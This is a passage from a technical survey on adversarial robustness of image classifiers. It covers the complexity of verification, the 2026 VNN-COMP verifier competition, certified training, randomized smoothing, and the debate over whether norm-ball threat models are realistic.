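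- Let the inputs a, b, c and so on range from 0 (false) to 1 (true). Together they form an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.5 around the point where every input is 0.5.
- For the clause "A or B or not C", add ReLU(c − a − b). When the inputs are all 0 or 1, this term is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true.
- For each variable, add ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1). This term is zero when a is 0 or 1, and positive in between.
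- Let the margin be the sum of all these terms.

The margin is never negative, and it reaches zero only at an assignment that makes every clause true. The network is therefore robust exactly when no such assignment exists, so a fast exact verifier could also decide 3-SAT quickly.

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and particular networks can be much easier to verify. The yearly competition for verifiers includes 100 networks built in a similar way from random 3-SAT problems with up to 100 variables. In 2026, four tools solved all of them (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026).

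Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, compared the difficulty of attacking a network with that of training a robust one. An attacker must determine whether a harmful change to an input exists, which is NP-hard. Marro and Lombardi proved that determining whether some choice of weights would rule out every harmful change is Σ₂ᵖ-hard, which most theorists believe is harder still, even for a single training example. They suggest this is one reason attackers have defeated so many defences.

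If the defender checks each input when it arrives, the attacker's task becomes harder than the defender's. Counter-Attack, a proof-of-concept defence, attacks every input it receives and rejects any that is too close to an input with a different label. The defender's task is NP-hard, while the attacker must find a wrongly labelled input with no such neighbour, which is Σ₂ᵖ-hard. Both are worst-case results. Gradient attacks on ordinary networks succeed within seconds, so the theory does not by itself explain how easily real networks fail. It is still a reason to verify inputs during use instead of relying on training alone.

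### The 2026 verification competition

VNN-COMP tests tools on thousands of instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The organisers run the tools themselves, on cloud computers of equal cost. A correct answer, whether a proof or a counterexample, earns 10 points, and a wrong answer loses 150. A timeout or "unknown" earns nothing. On each benchmark, the organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool gets 100. The 2026 main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, for a maximum score of 2,400.

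| Tool | Score | Instances solved | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1 |
| vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 94 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 0 |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound. The β refers to how it includes the results of earlier splits in the bounds. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built the runner-up, vibecheck, in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

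A verification tool needs 15 correct answers to offset the penalty for one wrong answer. On a benchmark of sentence classifiers, NeuralSAT solved 963 of 1,080 instances but gave 86 wrong answers, so its total was negative and its benchmark score was zero. Wrong answers include missing or invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs. The tool Agate had 955 wrong answers, and its developer reports that a last-minute bug had corrupted its counterexamples.

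In 2026 the organisers made their checks on counterexamples stricter. Earlier competitions had accepted counterexamples that missed the stated conditions by a small tolerance, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another found a "counterexample" just outside the ball of allowed inputs. The input must now lie exactly within the stated limits, and the organisers recompute the network's output with fixed software. If the output meets the conditions for an error only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that found it still gets its points, but the counterexample doesn't count against tools that proved the property.

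The tolerance is there because computers round numbers. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) give slightly different results, and a network adds up thousands of terms in an order that depends on the software and hardware. Most proofs treat the network as if it computed with exact real numbers. Meng and colleagues found only three works that took rounding into account. Rounding errors of a millionth are unlikely to invalidate a guarantee that the margin stays above 0.1, but they could invalidate a guarantee that it stays above 0.0000001.

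A proof is also only as reliable as the program that produced it, and the competition cannot directly check a claim that a property holds. A false proof earns full points if no tool finds a valid counterexample. SobolBox, for example, searches for errors by sampling and optimisation, and its developer states that its positive answers are not sound proofs. Those answers may well be right, but the competition gave 204 of them the same points as proofs and penalised SobolBox for only two wrong results.

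Some benchmarks address this weakness by including instances with known answers. SoundnessBench contains deliberately planted counterexamples that are hard for standard attacks to find. NeuralSAT gave 8 wrong answers on the benchmark's 60 instances, and the only wrong answer from α,β-CROWN also came from this benchmark. A stronger remedy would be to require each tool to output a proof that a small, separate program can check, which the organisers name as a long-term goal.

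### Which networks the tools can verify

Results for the winning tool show that size alone does not determine whether a network is verifiable:

| Benchmark | Weights | Input values | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet photographs | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 of 18 |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
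| Residual network, Tiny ImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 177 of 200 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |

α,β-CROWN left 209 instances unsolved, of which 77 came from the tiny vision transformers and none from VGG-16, the largest network. One reason is that some of the VGG-16 instances let only a single pixel vary. Another is that the designers of the transformer benchmark removed images on which an attack succeeded and images that a simple linear bound could prove robust, which left mainly difficult cases. The table therefore does not show that a transformer is harder to verify than VGG-16 on the same task. Transformers do, however, contain operations, such as products of two varying quantities, that are harder to approximate with straight lines than a ReLU is.

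Another tool, ACT, received credit for all 200 transformer instances, but that result needs independent confirmation. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks, and the transformer benchmark's designers warn that it may not expose unsound tools because they removed nearly all images with known counterexamples.

The ReluSplitter benchmark shows more directly that the difficulty of verification depends on how a network represents a function. It rewrites networks to have more unstable ReLUs while computing the same outputs, which makes a property harder to prove without changing whether it holds. On this benchmark, α,β-CROWN solved all 120 instances and PyRAT solved 94.

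The same tools can prove robustness to some natural perturbations if someone first describes the changes as a set. One benchmark tests whether a classifier of indoor objects keeps its label when the camera moves, and α,β-CROWN solved 99 of its 100 instances. The movements are tiny, however, such as a hundredth of a millimetre or a few ten-thousandths of a degree. For the sentence classifiers mentioned above, the designers paraphrased each sentence, converted the versions into vectors of 30 numbers, and took the smallest box containing them. The tools found counterexamples in 662 of the 1,080 instances and proved robustness in the other 418. A counterexample here is a point in the box, and it may not correspond to any actual sentence.

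### Certified training

Adversarial training often produces networks that resist every known attack but no verifier can prove robust in a reasonable time. De Palma trained such networks and ran a branch-and-bound verifier on the first 500 test images for up to 600 seconds each. On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation radius of 2/255, accuracy under AutoAttack was 73.26% on the full test set, but the verifier proved only 1.2% of the 500 images robust, and it proved none at 8/255.

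Certified training therefore makes the proof part of the training objective. In its basic form, it uses interval bounds:

1. Propagate the ball around a training image through the network as intervals.
2. Compute the lowest possible margin against each wrong class.
3. Calculate the cross-entropy loss from these worst-case margins.
4. Update the weights to lower this loss.

The resulting loss is an upper bound on the worst loss in the ball, while an attack finds a lower bound. For the two-pixel network at radius 0.1, the true lowest margin is 0.1, which gives a loss of ln(1 + e^(−0.1)) ≈ 0.644. The interval bound on the margin is −0.1, which gives a loss of 0.744. Training on the interval loss makes the network more robust and also favours weights that keep the intervals narrow.

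Surprisingly, networks trained with loose interval bounds have generally had higher certified accuracy than those trained with tighter linear bounds. The usual explanation is that a tighter bound changes less smoothly as the weights change, which makes it harder to minimise. But interval training by itself lowers clean accuracy a great deal, because the network has to satisfy bounds that include cases no input can produce.

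Newer methods mix the two losses:

L = (1 − α)·L_attack + α·L_interval.

The mixture is adversarial training at α = 0 and pure interval training at α = 1. It is no longer an upper bound on the worst-case loss, but the certificates are still valid because a separate verifier produces them after training.

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* replaces the attack loss with a comparison between two networks. An adversarially trained teacher classifies the original image, and a student network is trained to give similar probabilities on the attacked version. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, pure interval training had reached 67.5% clean and 56.0% certified accuracy. Most of the improvement since then came from the mixed loss, which raised these to 78.8% and 64.4%. Adding the teacher raised them further, to 79.2% and 65.1%.

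The following results compare each student with its teacher, which has the same seven-layer design. AutoAttack and the verifier used the same ℓ∞ radius.

| Test set and radius | Student, clean | Student, AutoAttack | Student, certified | Teacher, clean | Teacher, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.25% | 98.55% | 98.53% | 99.47% | 98.97% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.85% | 94.64% | 93.98% | 99.43% | 93.83% |
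| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% | 88.67% | 72.41% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% | 73.55% | 41.99% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 40.06% | 31.14% | 28.19% | 46.78% | 33.16% |

At 8/255, the student's true robust accuracy lies between 35.84% and 36.69%. The teacher is probably more robust, since attacks fail on 41.99% of images, but nobody has proved a robust accuracy close to that figure. Its developers put its certified accuracy at about zero because the verifier could not prove any of the first ten images robust within 1,000 seconds. Ten images is a small sample, and the estimate may be far too low for the Tiny ImageNet teacher. De Palma's verifier proved 17.4% of 500 images robust for a similar teacher, and at that rate ten failures in a row would happen about 15% of the time.

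Certification barely lowers clean accuracy on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 at the larger radius it lowers it by about 20 points compared with the teacher. SortNet, which uses a different design, has the highest certified accuracy in that comparison, at 40.39%. When no pixel changes by more than ε, none of SortNet's scores can change by more than ε. The margin can therefore fall by at most 2ε, so a margin larger than 2ε on the original image proves that the prediction cannot change. At the smaller radius of 2/255, SortNet's certified accuracy is 56.94%, about 8 points below the student's.

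The best known accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is above 73%, more than 30 points higher than SortNet's certified accuracy. The gap exists partly because the certifiable networks are less robust, as their scores under AutoAttack show, and partly because the more robust networks lack proofs of their robustness.

Slow verification can also lower the measured scores. Ladner and colleagues report results for six networks with certified training, on which α,β-CROWN ran for up to 1,000 seconds per image. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the standard network had 83.54% clean and 66.04% certified accuracy, while a wider version had 85.37% clean but only 60.28% certified accuracy. The verifier timed out on 14.33% of the images for the wider network, so its robust accuracy could be as high as 74.6%, and it may well be more robust than the standard one. Across the six networks, 2,994 of 60,000 images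 timed out, which at 1,000 seconds each took about 35 days of computing time.

Each proof covers the neighbourhood of one input. Certified accuracy on a test set estimates how often proofs will succeed on similar images, but each new image needs its own proof. That proof can show only that the network's prediction stays the same throughout the neighbourhood, not that it is correct. A depot that spent ten seconds verifying robustness for each of 100,000 parcel labels a day would need twelve computers running around the clock. Simple interval or linear bounds would be much faster but would prove fewer of the predictions robust.

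When a network has few inputs, a proof can cover much more than a small neighbourhood. The ACAS Xu networks receive five numbers that describe the positions and movements of two aircraft, and engineers can state a property for whole ranges of these numbers. Another benchmark, on safety certificates for control systems with two to six inputs, requires proofs over the entire range of states. α,β-CROWN settled all 12 of its instances, six with proofs and six with counterexamples. This approach doesn't work for photographs, because nobody can write down inequalities that describe which pixel values show a cat.

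## Proving robustness by adding random noise

Randomized smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an input, classifies each copy with the network, and returns the most frequent class. This only requires running the network, whereas a verifier has to follow the network's arithmetic through every layer, which gets harder as networks grow. Lecuyer and colleagues used this method earlier to prove robustness, but with a looser guarantee. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the largest radius around an input within which the returned class is guaranteed to stay the same, given only the share of noisy copies assigned to each class.

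Let f be any classifier, called the base classifier. The smoothed classifier g is

g(x) = the class c with the highest probability P( f(x + η) = c ),

where η is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every pixel value. If f labels 93% of the noisy copies of a picture "cat", 5% "dog" and 2% "truck", then g labels the picture "cat".

### The guarantee

Let A be the most frequent class among the noisy copies of x. Write p_A for the probability that f labels a noisy copy A, and p_B for the probability of the runner-up class. As before, Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 2.33. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues states that g returns A for every input within an ℓ2 distance of less than

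R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

from x. The theorem assumes nothing about f, which can be a network of any size or design. It also holds with a lower bound in place of p_A and an upper bound in place of p_B.

For example, if σ = 0.5, p_A is at least 0.99 and p_B is at most 0.01, the radius is 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33) ≈ 1.16. An attacker with a smaller ℓ2 limit of 1 could change one pixel value from black to white, or change 1,000 values by eight grey levels each.

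### Why the worst base classifier is a half-space

Suppose there are only two classes and an attacker adds a perturbation δ to x. The noisy copies used to form a cloud centred on x, and now they form the same cloud centred on x + δ. All we know about f is that it labels at least a share p_A of the original cloud A. The proof finds the f for which the shift does the most damage:

1. After the shift, points that lie far in the direction of δ are more common than before, and points on the opposite side are less common. The ratio of the new density to the old depends only on how far a point lies along δ.
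2. Class A loses the most votes if f gives it the points with the lowest ratios, up to a share p_A of the original cloud. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about statistical tests, proves this.
3. Those points form a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. The boundary lies at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x.
4. The shift moves the centre of the cloud towards the boundary by ‖δ‖, the length of δ. The share of A falls to Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ ).
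5. Class A keeps its majority as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). This equals R, because p_B = 1 − p_A when there are two classes.

With p_A = 0.99 and σ = 0.5, a perturbation of length 1 leaves A with at least Φ(0.33) ≈ 63% of the votes. At length 1.16, A's share can fall to 50%. With more than two classes, the runner-up has its own half-space on the far side in the proof, and the bound comes from the shift at which the two shares become equal.

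For any perturbation longer than R, some half-space classifier matches the known probabilities and makes g change its answer, so nobody can prove a larger radius from p_A and p_B alone. A particular network may still be much more robust than its certificate guarantees. For example, Cohen and colleagues construct a classifier for which g gives the same answer everywhere, although the theorem certifies only a tiny radius.

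### How sampling limits the radius

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a large neural network, so the certification program estimates it:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most frequent class as the guess for A.
2. Classify 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how many f labels A.
3. Compute a lower bound on p_A that is wrong with a probability of at most α = 0.001.
4. If the bound is above one half, return A and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise, abstain.

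The last step assumes that all the remaining probability belongs to the runner-up. This is usually close to the truth, but it can make the program abstain on an input that the theorem would certify. For example, if p_A is 0.45 and no other class exceeds 0.05, the theorem gives a radius of 0.38 at σ = 0.5.

About 99,100 votes out of 100,000 give a lower bound of 0.99. If all 100,000 copies agree, the bound is still not 1. With a true p_A below 0.001^(1/100,000) ≈ 0.99993, unanimity would have a probability of less than 0.1%, but any higher p_A remains possible. The radius is therefore at most 0.5 × 3.81 ≈ 1.9, even if g is robust at every distance. More samples help very slowly:

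| Noisy copies, all in agreement | Lower bound on p_A | Certified radius at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.999993 | 2.17 |

A radius of 2.5 would take about 24 million copies. In practice, anyone who wants a larger radius has to use more noise.

### From an average to a worst case

Randomized smoothing uses the average behavior of the original network f to give a worst-case guarantee for the smoothed classifier g. If A is the correct class, that average is p_A, the share of f's answers that are correct under random noise. The guarantee doesn't cover f itself, which can be almost perfect in noise and still fail after a tiny chosen change. It may have an error right next to x, or even at x, but such errors can fill so little of the surrounding space that they hardly affect the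 vote. To change g's answer, an attacker has to shift the whole noise cloud until another class gets more votes than A.

Ford and colleagues used the formula for two classes to estimate the distance to the nearest error. For an error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1, the formula gives a distance of 0.23. This is a proven minimum for the smoothed classifier but only an estimate for the original network, whose nearest error can be much closer.

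Smoothing therefore helps to the extent that a network has errors closer to the input than a flat boundary would be. A two-class linear classifier has no such errors because its boundary is flat, and Cohen and colleagues prove that smoothing leaves all its answers unchanged. The linear classifier from the earlier example, with 3,072 weights of ±1 and a margin of 10, is 10/√3,072 ≈ 0.18 from its boundary. At σ = 0.1 it labels 96.4% of noisy copies correctly, and the theorem certifies a radius of exactly that distance.

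Even here, the network has to handle random changes much larger than the chosen changes it is guaranteed to withstand. At σ = 0.5, the noise typically has an ℓ2 length of 28 on a CIFAR-10 image and 194 on a 224 by 224 ImageNet photograph. In both cases, classifying 99% of noisy copies correctly guarantees robustness only to changes of length up to 1.16.

High average accuracy in noise also doesn't guarantee high certified accuracy, because the errors may be spread evenly over the images. Suppose one network is right on 80% of the noisy copies of every image. At σ = 0.5, its certified radius is at most 0.42 for every image, so its certified accuracy at radius 0.5 is zero. Another network is right on 99% of the copies for four images in five and on 4% for the rest. Its average accuracy is also 80%, and so is its certified accuracy at radius 0.5. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025)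 reports a milder effect of this kind, in which taking five votes instead of one lowered clean accuracy but raised certified accuracy, because easy images gained even larger majorities.

### Results on ImageNet

Networks trained on clean photographs do badly at these noise levels, so Cohen and colleagues trained a separate ResNet-50 on noisy images for each σ. At the time, smoothing was the only method that had certified networks on full-size ImageNet photographs. Certifying one image took 110 seconds on a graphics card.

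Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, avoided the special training by putting a denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier. They treated the pair as the base classifier, so the theorem applies unchanged. The denoiser was a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove noise from pictures. They matched its noise setting to σ and ran it only once per noisy copy. Running it in many small random steps, as in image generation, gave sharper pictures but could add details that belong to another class.

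The table gives the certified accuracy of both methods at several ℓ2 radii, with accuracy at radius zero in the "Clean" column.

| Method | σ | Clean | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cohen and colleagues | 0.5 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 29% | 0% | 0% |
| Cohen and colleagues | 1.0 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 26% | 19% | 12% |
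| Carlini and colleagues | 0.25 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Carlini and colleagues | 0.5 | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Carlini and colleagues | 1.0 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 35.5% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

The zeros come from the sampling limit, since even a unanimous vote cannot certify those radii. More noise raises the limit but lowers accuracy at small radii, because it destroys more of the picture. The denoiser helped most when there was little noise. It beat the best earlier method by 14 points at a radius of 0.5, but at a radius of 3 some specially trained networks did better, reaching up to 23.4%.

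In 2025, researchers raised accuracy at large radii and reduced the computation required. In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) trained a single network to represent a picture in the same way at different noise levels, which removes the need for a separate denoiser. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) kept the denoiser but applied adversarial training to the noise. During training, they searched for noise that the denoiser removes badly enough to mislead the classifier, and trained the classifier on the results.

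Lei and colleagues measured the times below for certifying one image on an A800 graphics card. The DensePure method denoises in several steps and takes repeated votes.

| Method | Noisy copies | Clean | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lei and colleagues | 10,000 | 76.6% | 62.6% | 45.2% | 27.0% | 6 s |
| Lei and colleagues, deeper network | 100,000 | 77.4% | 64.0% | 51.2% | 32.6% | 1 min 41 s |
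| Diffusion denoiser with a smaller classifier | 10,000 | 76.2% | 61.0% | 41.4% | 21.2% | 3 min 52 s |
| DensePure | 10,000 | 77.8% | 64.6% | 38.4% | 18.4% | 52 min 20 s |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 10,000 | 79% | 74% | 64% | 40% | not reported |

Hedayatnia and colleagues report the highest figures in the table, but they tested only 100 images, so the 74% has a standard error of more than four points. It is not clearly better than the 71.1% that Carlini and colleagues measured on 1,000 images with a larger classifier. The improvement at large radii is more convincing, with 29% certified at a radius of 3, compared with 13.1%.

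*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to avoid most of the noisy runs. The method treats the network's internal features as a linear function of the noise near the input, derives an approximate distribution of the network's outputs, and samples from that distribution. On small devices such as the Raspberry Pi, this was up to 494 times faster than ordinary smoothing. The paper presents the certificates as formally valid, but the samples come from the approximation, not the network. The confidence bound accounts for random sampling error but not for errors in the approximation, so the proof lacks the original theorem's main strength, which is that it holds for any network.

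### Abstentions and false certificates

The guarantee applies to a vote over all possible noise, but a system in use can classify only a limited number of noisy copies of each image. Predicting without a certificate takes far fewer copies than certifying. With 100 copies per image, the ImageNet classifier of Cohen and colleagues took 0.15 seconds per prediction and abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close. It abstained on 4% with 1,000 copies and on 1% with 10,000.

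An attacker can force abstentions even within the certified radius. In the example with σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, a perturbation of length 1 can reduce the share of A to 63%. If the remaining votes all go to one other class, the winner needs at least 67 of 100 votes at a failure probability of 0.001, so the classifier would usually abstain. Abstaining is safer than giving a wrong label if a person can take over, but it still helps an attacker who only wants to disable the system. A remedy is to use more copies, or to certify only the smaller radius within which A keeps a large lead.

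A certificate can also be false, with a probability of up to 0.1% per image in most experiments. *LipNeXt* (2026), which proposes a rival method with deterministic proofs, argues that this risk rules out smoothing for security-critical uses and that lowering it would take many more noisy copies. But with 100,000 unanimous votes at σ = 0.5, lowering the failure probability from one in a thousand to one in a billion reduces the radius only from 1.91 to 1.77, and three times as many copies would restore the original radius. The amount of computation needed for certification is a stronger objection than the risk of a false certificate, at least where a failure probability of one in a billion is acceptable.

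### Weak guarantees in the ℓ∞ norm

If we know only the vote shares under Gaussian noise, the changes to the input that we can prove won't alter the prediction form exactly an ℓ2 ball. Changing each of d pixel values by ε gives an ℓ2 norm of ε√d, so a certified ℓ2 radius R guarantees ℓ∞ robustness only up to R/√d.

On CIFAR-10, the ℓ2 guarantee from random noise can be large enough to cover the smaller of the usual ℓ∞ limits, 2/255. An ℓ2 radius of 0.5 covers an ℓ∞ radius of 2.3/255, and Carlini and colleagues certified 65.5% of test images at that ℓ2 radius with a fine-tuned classifier. This is about as good as the deterministic result of 65.1% at 2/255, although their classifier had also learned from a much larger image collection. The larger limit, 8/255, would require an ℓ2 radius of 1.74. Cohen and colleagues certified only 14% of images at a radius of 1.5, while SortNet's deterministic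 proofs cover 40.39% at 8/255.

On ImageNet, an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 guarantees robustness to a change of only a third of a grey level in every value. The usual limit of 4/255 would require an ℓ2 radius of 6.1, twice the largest radius in the results above. Using larger pictures does not increase the ℓ∞ radius. Cohen and colleagues show that doubling the number of pixels per side allows twice the σ and twice the ℓ2 radius, because averaging each block of four pixels halves the noise's standard deviation, but √d doubles as well. Even with 100,000 unanimous votes, certifying 4/255 on ImageNet would require a σ of about 1.6. The clean accuracy of Cohen and colleagues' classifiers had already fallen from 67% to 44% as σ rose from 0.25 to 1.

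## Whether robustness to small perturbations is the right standard

Nearly all the attacks and proofs described so far restrict perturbations to a small norm ball around a test image. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, asked whether anyone would attack a real system under this restriction. They looked for a product or service where an attacker would have to make an undetectable change, and found no convincing example.

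### What real attackers can do

Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by the inputs they are free to submit:

- An attacker may receive an ordinary input and have to change it in ways that a person cannot notice.
- An attacker may make obvious changes as long as the content survives. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the picture to get past a copyright detector, and the viewers won't mind.
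- An attacker may submit anything that arouses no suspicion, such as a disguise that guards take for a normal face.
- An attacker may submit anything that delivers a payload. A spammer can write any message that still advertises the product.
- An attacker may submit anything at all. A thief who wants to unlock a stolen phone can hold any object in front of its camera.

A norm ball describes undetectable changes better than it describes other kinds, but it describes even those poorly. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is hard to notice, yet it usually moves the picture far outside the ball. Researchers often justify norm balls by citing the threat of altered road signs. Gilmer and colleagues reply that an attacker who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works on every car.

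They also tested the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which nobody had broken within its ℓ∞ radius of 0.3. When they changed only the background and left the digits legible, its accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a line across the digit at a random angle also caused errors, after a median of six tries.

In the simplest attack, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker submits unmodified inputs until the network gets one wrong. Adversarial training can make this easier because it often lowers accuracy on clean inputs. At the clean accuracies that Mądry and colleagues reported on CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network would misclassify at least one of ten random test images about 74% of the time, compared with about 39% for the ordinary network.

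### The case for certifying norm balls anyway

Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, concede that the norm-bounded attacker is artificial. Real attackers have other options, and few of them can set every pixel value. They defend the research with an argument that has four main premises:

1. A change too small for people to notice does not change the right answer. A network for security-critical use must therefore withstand such changes, whatever else it must withstand.
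2. Work on norm balls helps with other changes. The rotated versions of a picture do not form a norm ball, but a verifier can put a limit on the angle and use similar methods.
3. A proof needs a formal definition of the allowed changes, and nobody can give one for "looks the same to a person". If a second network judges similarity, an attacker can fool both networks at once.
4. Testing with attacks never settles whether a defence works, because someone may find a better attack. A proof covers every attack within the set.

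The first premise is the strongest, but it makes norm-ball robustness only a minimum requirement, which is compatible with most of what Gilmer and colleagues say. The third explains why researchers prove results about norm balls, but it doesn't show that those results address the threats a particular system faces. The fourth is correct within the stated set but doesn't cover attacks outside it. Much of the practical value of this research therefore depends on the second premise, which experiments can test.

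### Robustness to attacks outside the training set

*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-UA, a benchmark that tests networks against attacks their developers did not use in training. One of its six attacks limits the ℓ1 norm, the total size of all pixel changes. The others warp the image, alter its JPEG encoding, or add fog, snow or a patterned texture called Gabor noise. A program adjusts the details of each attack to cause an error, and light snow chosen this way causes more errors than heavy random snow.

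For each attack, Kang and colleagues measure a network's accuracy at six strengths. They compare it with the best accuracy that adversarial training against that same attack achieved:

UAR = 100 × (sum of the network's six accuracies) / (sum of the six best accuracies).

A score of 100 means the network does as well as networks trained on that attack. The final score, mUAR, is the average over the six attacks. The table gives results for a ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes after adversarial training in ℓ∞ balls of different sizes.

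| Training radius in grey levels | Clean accuracy | Score against ℓ∞ attacks | Average score against the six unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Training against perturbations in a small norm ball also helps against other attacks. A radius of four grey levels triples the average score and lowers clean accuracy by about 3 points. But as the radius grows from 8 to 16 levels, the score against ℓ∞ attacks keeps rising while the score against unforeseen attacks falls, so a developer who tested only with ℓ∞ attacks would wrongly conclude that robustness was still improving.

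Training with ℓ2 perturbations did better, with an average score of up to 50.7. Training on both norms together took twice the computation and reached 50.9. AugMix, which uses no attacks and trains on random mixtures of image edits, raised the score of another ResNet-50 from 13.2 to 23.2.

A later version of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* presents nineteen attacks outside the usual norms. According to *Position* (2024), a paper on open problems in this area, the benchmark uses only eight attacks at three strengths, to keep tests on ImageNet practical. *Position* also reports that researchers understand little about which other attacks a given defence will withstand.

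An average over attacks can also hide a complete failure against one of them. In *MultiRobustBench*, Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 networks against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each, for a total of 180 attacks. The types included attacks limited by each of the three common norms, colour changes, small displacements of pixels, elastic warping, and changes limited by a learned measure of visual similarity. For each attack, they divided the network's accuracy by that of a ResNet-18 trained against that attack. Their public leaderboard, also called MultiRobustBench, ranks networks separately by the average of these ratios and by the lowest.

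The highest average was 67.76%, but none of the 16 networks had a lowest ratio above 3.30%. Because no ResNet-18 can exceed 100% accuracy, each network's accuracy fell to 3.3% or less under at least one attack, below the 10% expected from guessing. In a further experiment, extra training data raised the average but hardly changed the lowest ratio. Warping was especially hard to withstand, and no network averaged more than 38.48% against elastic attacks.

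The second premise of Mangal and colleagues therefore holds on average across attack types but fails for the worst type, which an attacker will use if able to choose.

### Networks that ignore changes they should notice

A network can also be too robust. If a small change turns an image of a 3 into a 5, the network should change its answer, but one trained to ignore small changes may not. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues produced such images from MNIST digits in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020). Their program took a digit, found the most similar digit of another class after small rotations and shifts, and altered the original to resemble it within a set limit. One researcher also altered 50 digits by hand.

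Forty people then labelled the altered digits, mixed with unaltered ones. The researchers counted an alteration as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label. With an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3, the program succeeded on 21% of digits and the researcher on 26%. With a limit of 0.4, the program succeeded on 37% and the researcher on 88%.

Tramèr and colleagues tested the images with the 0.4 limit on a network whose developers had proved 87% accuracy at that radius. The network kept the original label on 96% of the program's 100 images, but it agreed with the people on only 63% of them (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On the handmade images it agreed with them 12% of the time, about as good as guessing. The proof is correct, but it shows only that the network's answer stays the same, even when the changes to an image have made the original label wrong.

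Mangal and colleagues state the underlying assumption in their guarantee for certified accuracy, which requires the correct label to be constant throughout each ball.

Using a smaller radius helps, since 0.4 is a very large change, but it also excludes more of the harmless changes that a network should withstand. In one ImageNet photograph, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple changed the image by an ℓ2 distance of 19, while random noise at the same ℓ2 distance was imperceptible, so any ℓ2 radius that includes the noise also includes the replacement.

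A better distance than ℓ2 could reduce this conflict, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding one that removes it completely is as hard as the original classification task. If a distance always placed pictures of the same class closer together than pictures of different classes, the labelled example nearest to any new picture would have the right label, and copying that label would classify every picture correctly.

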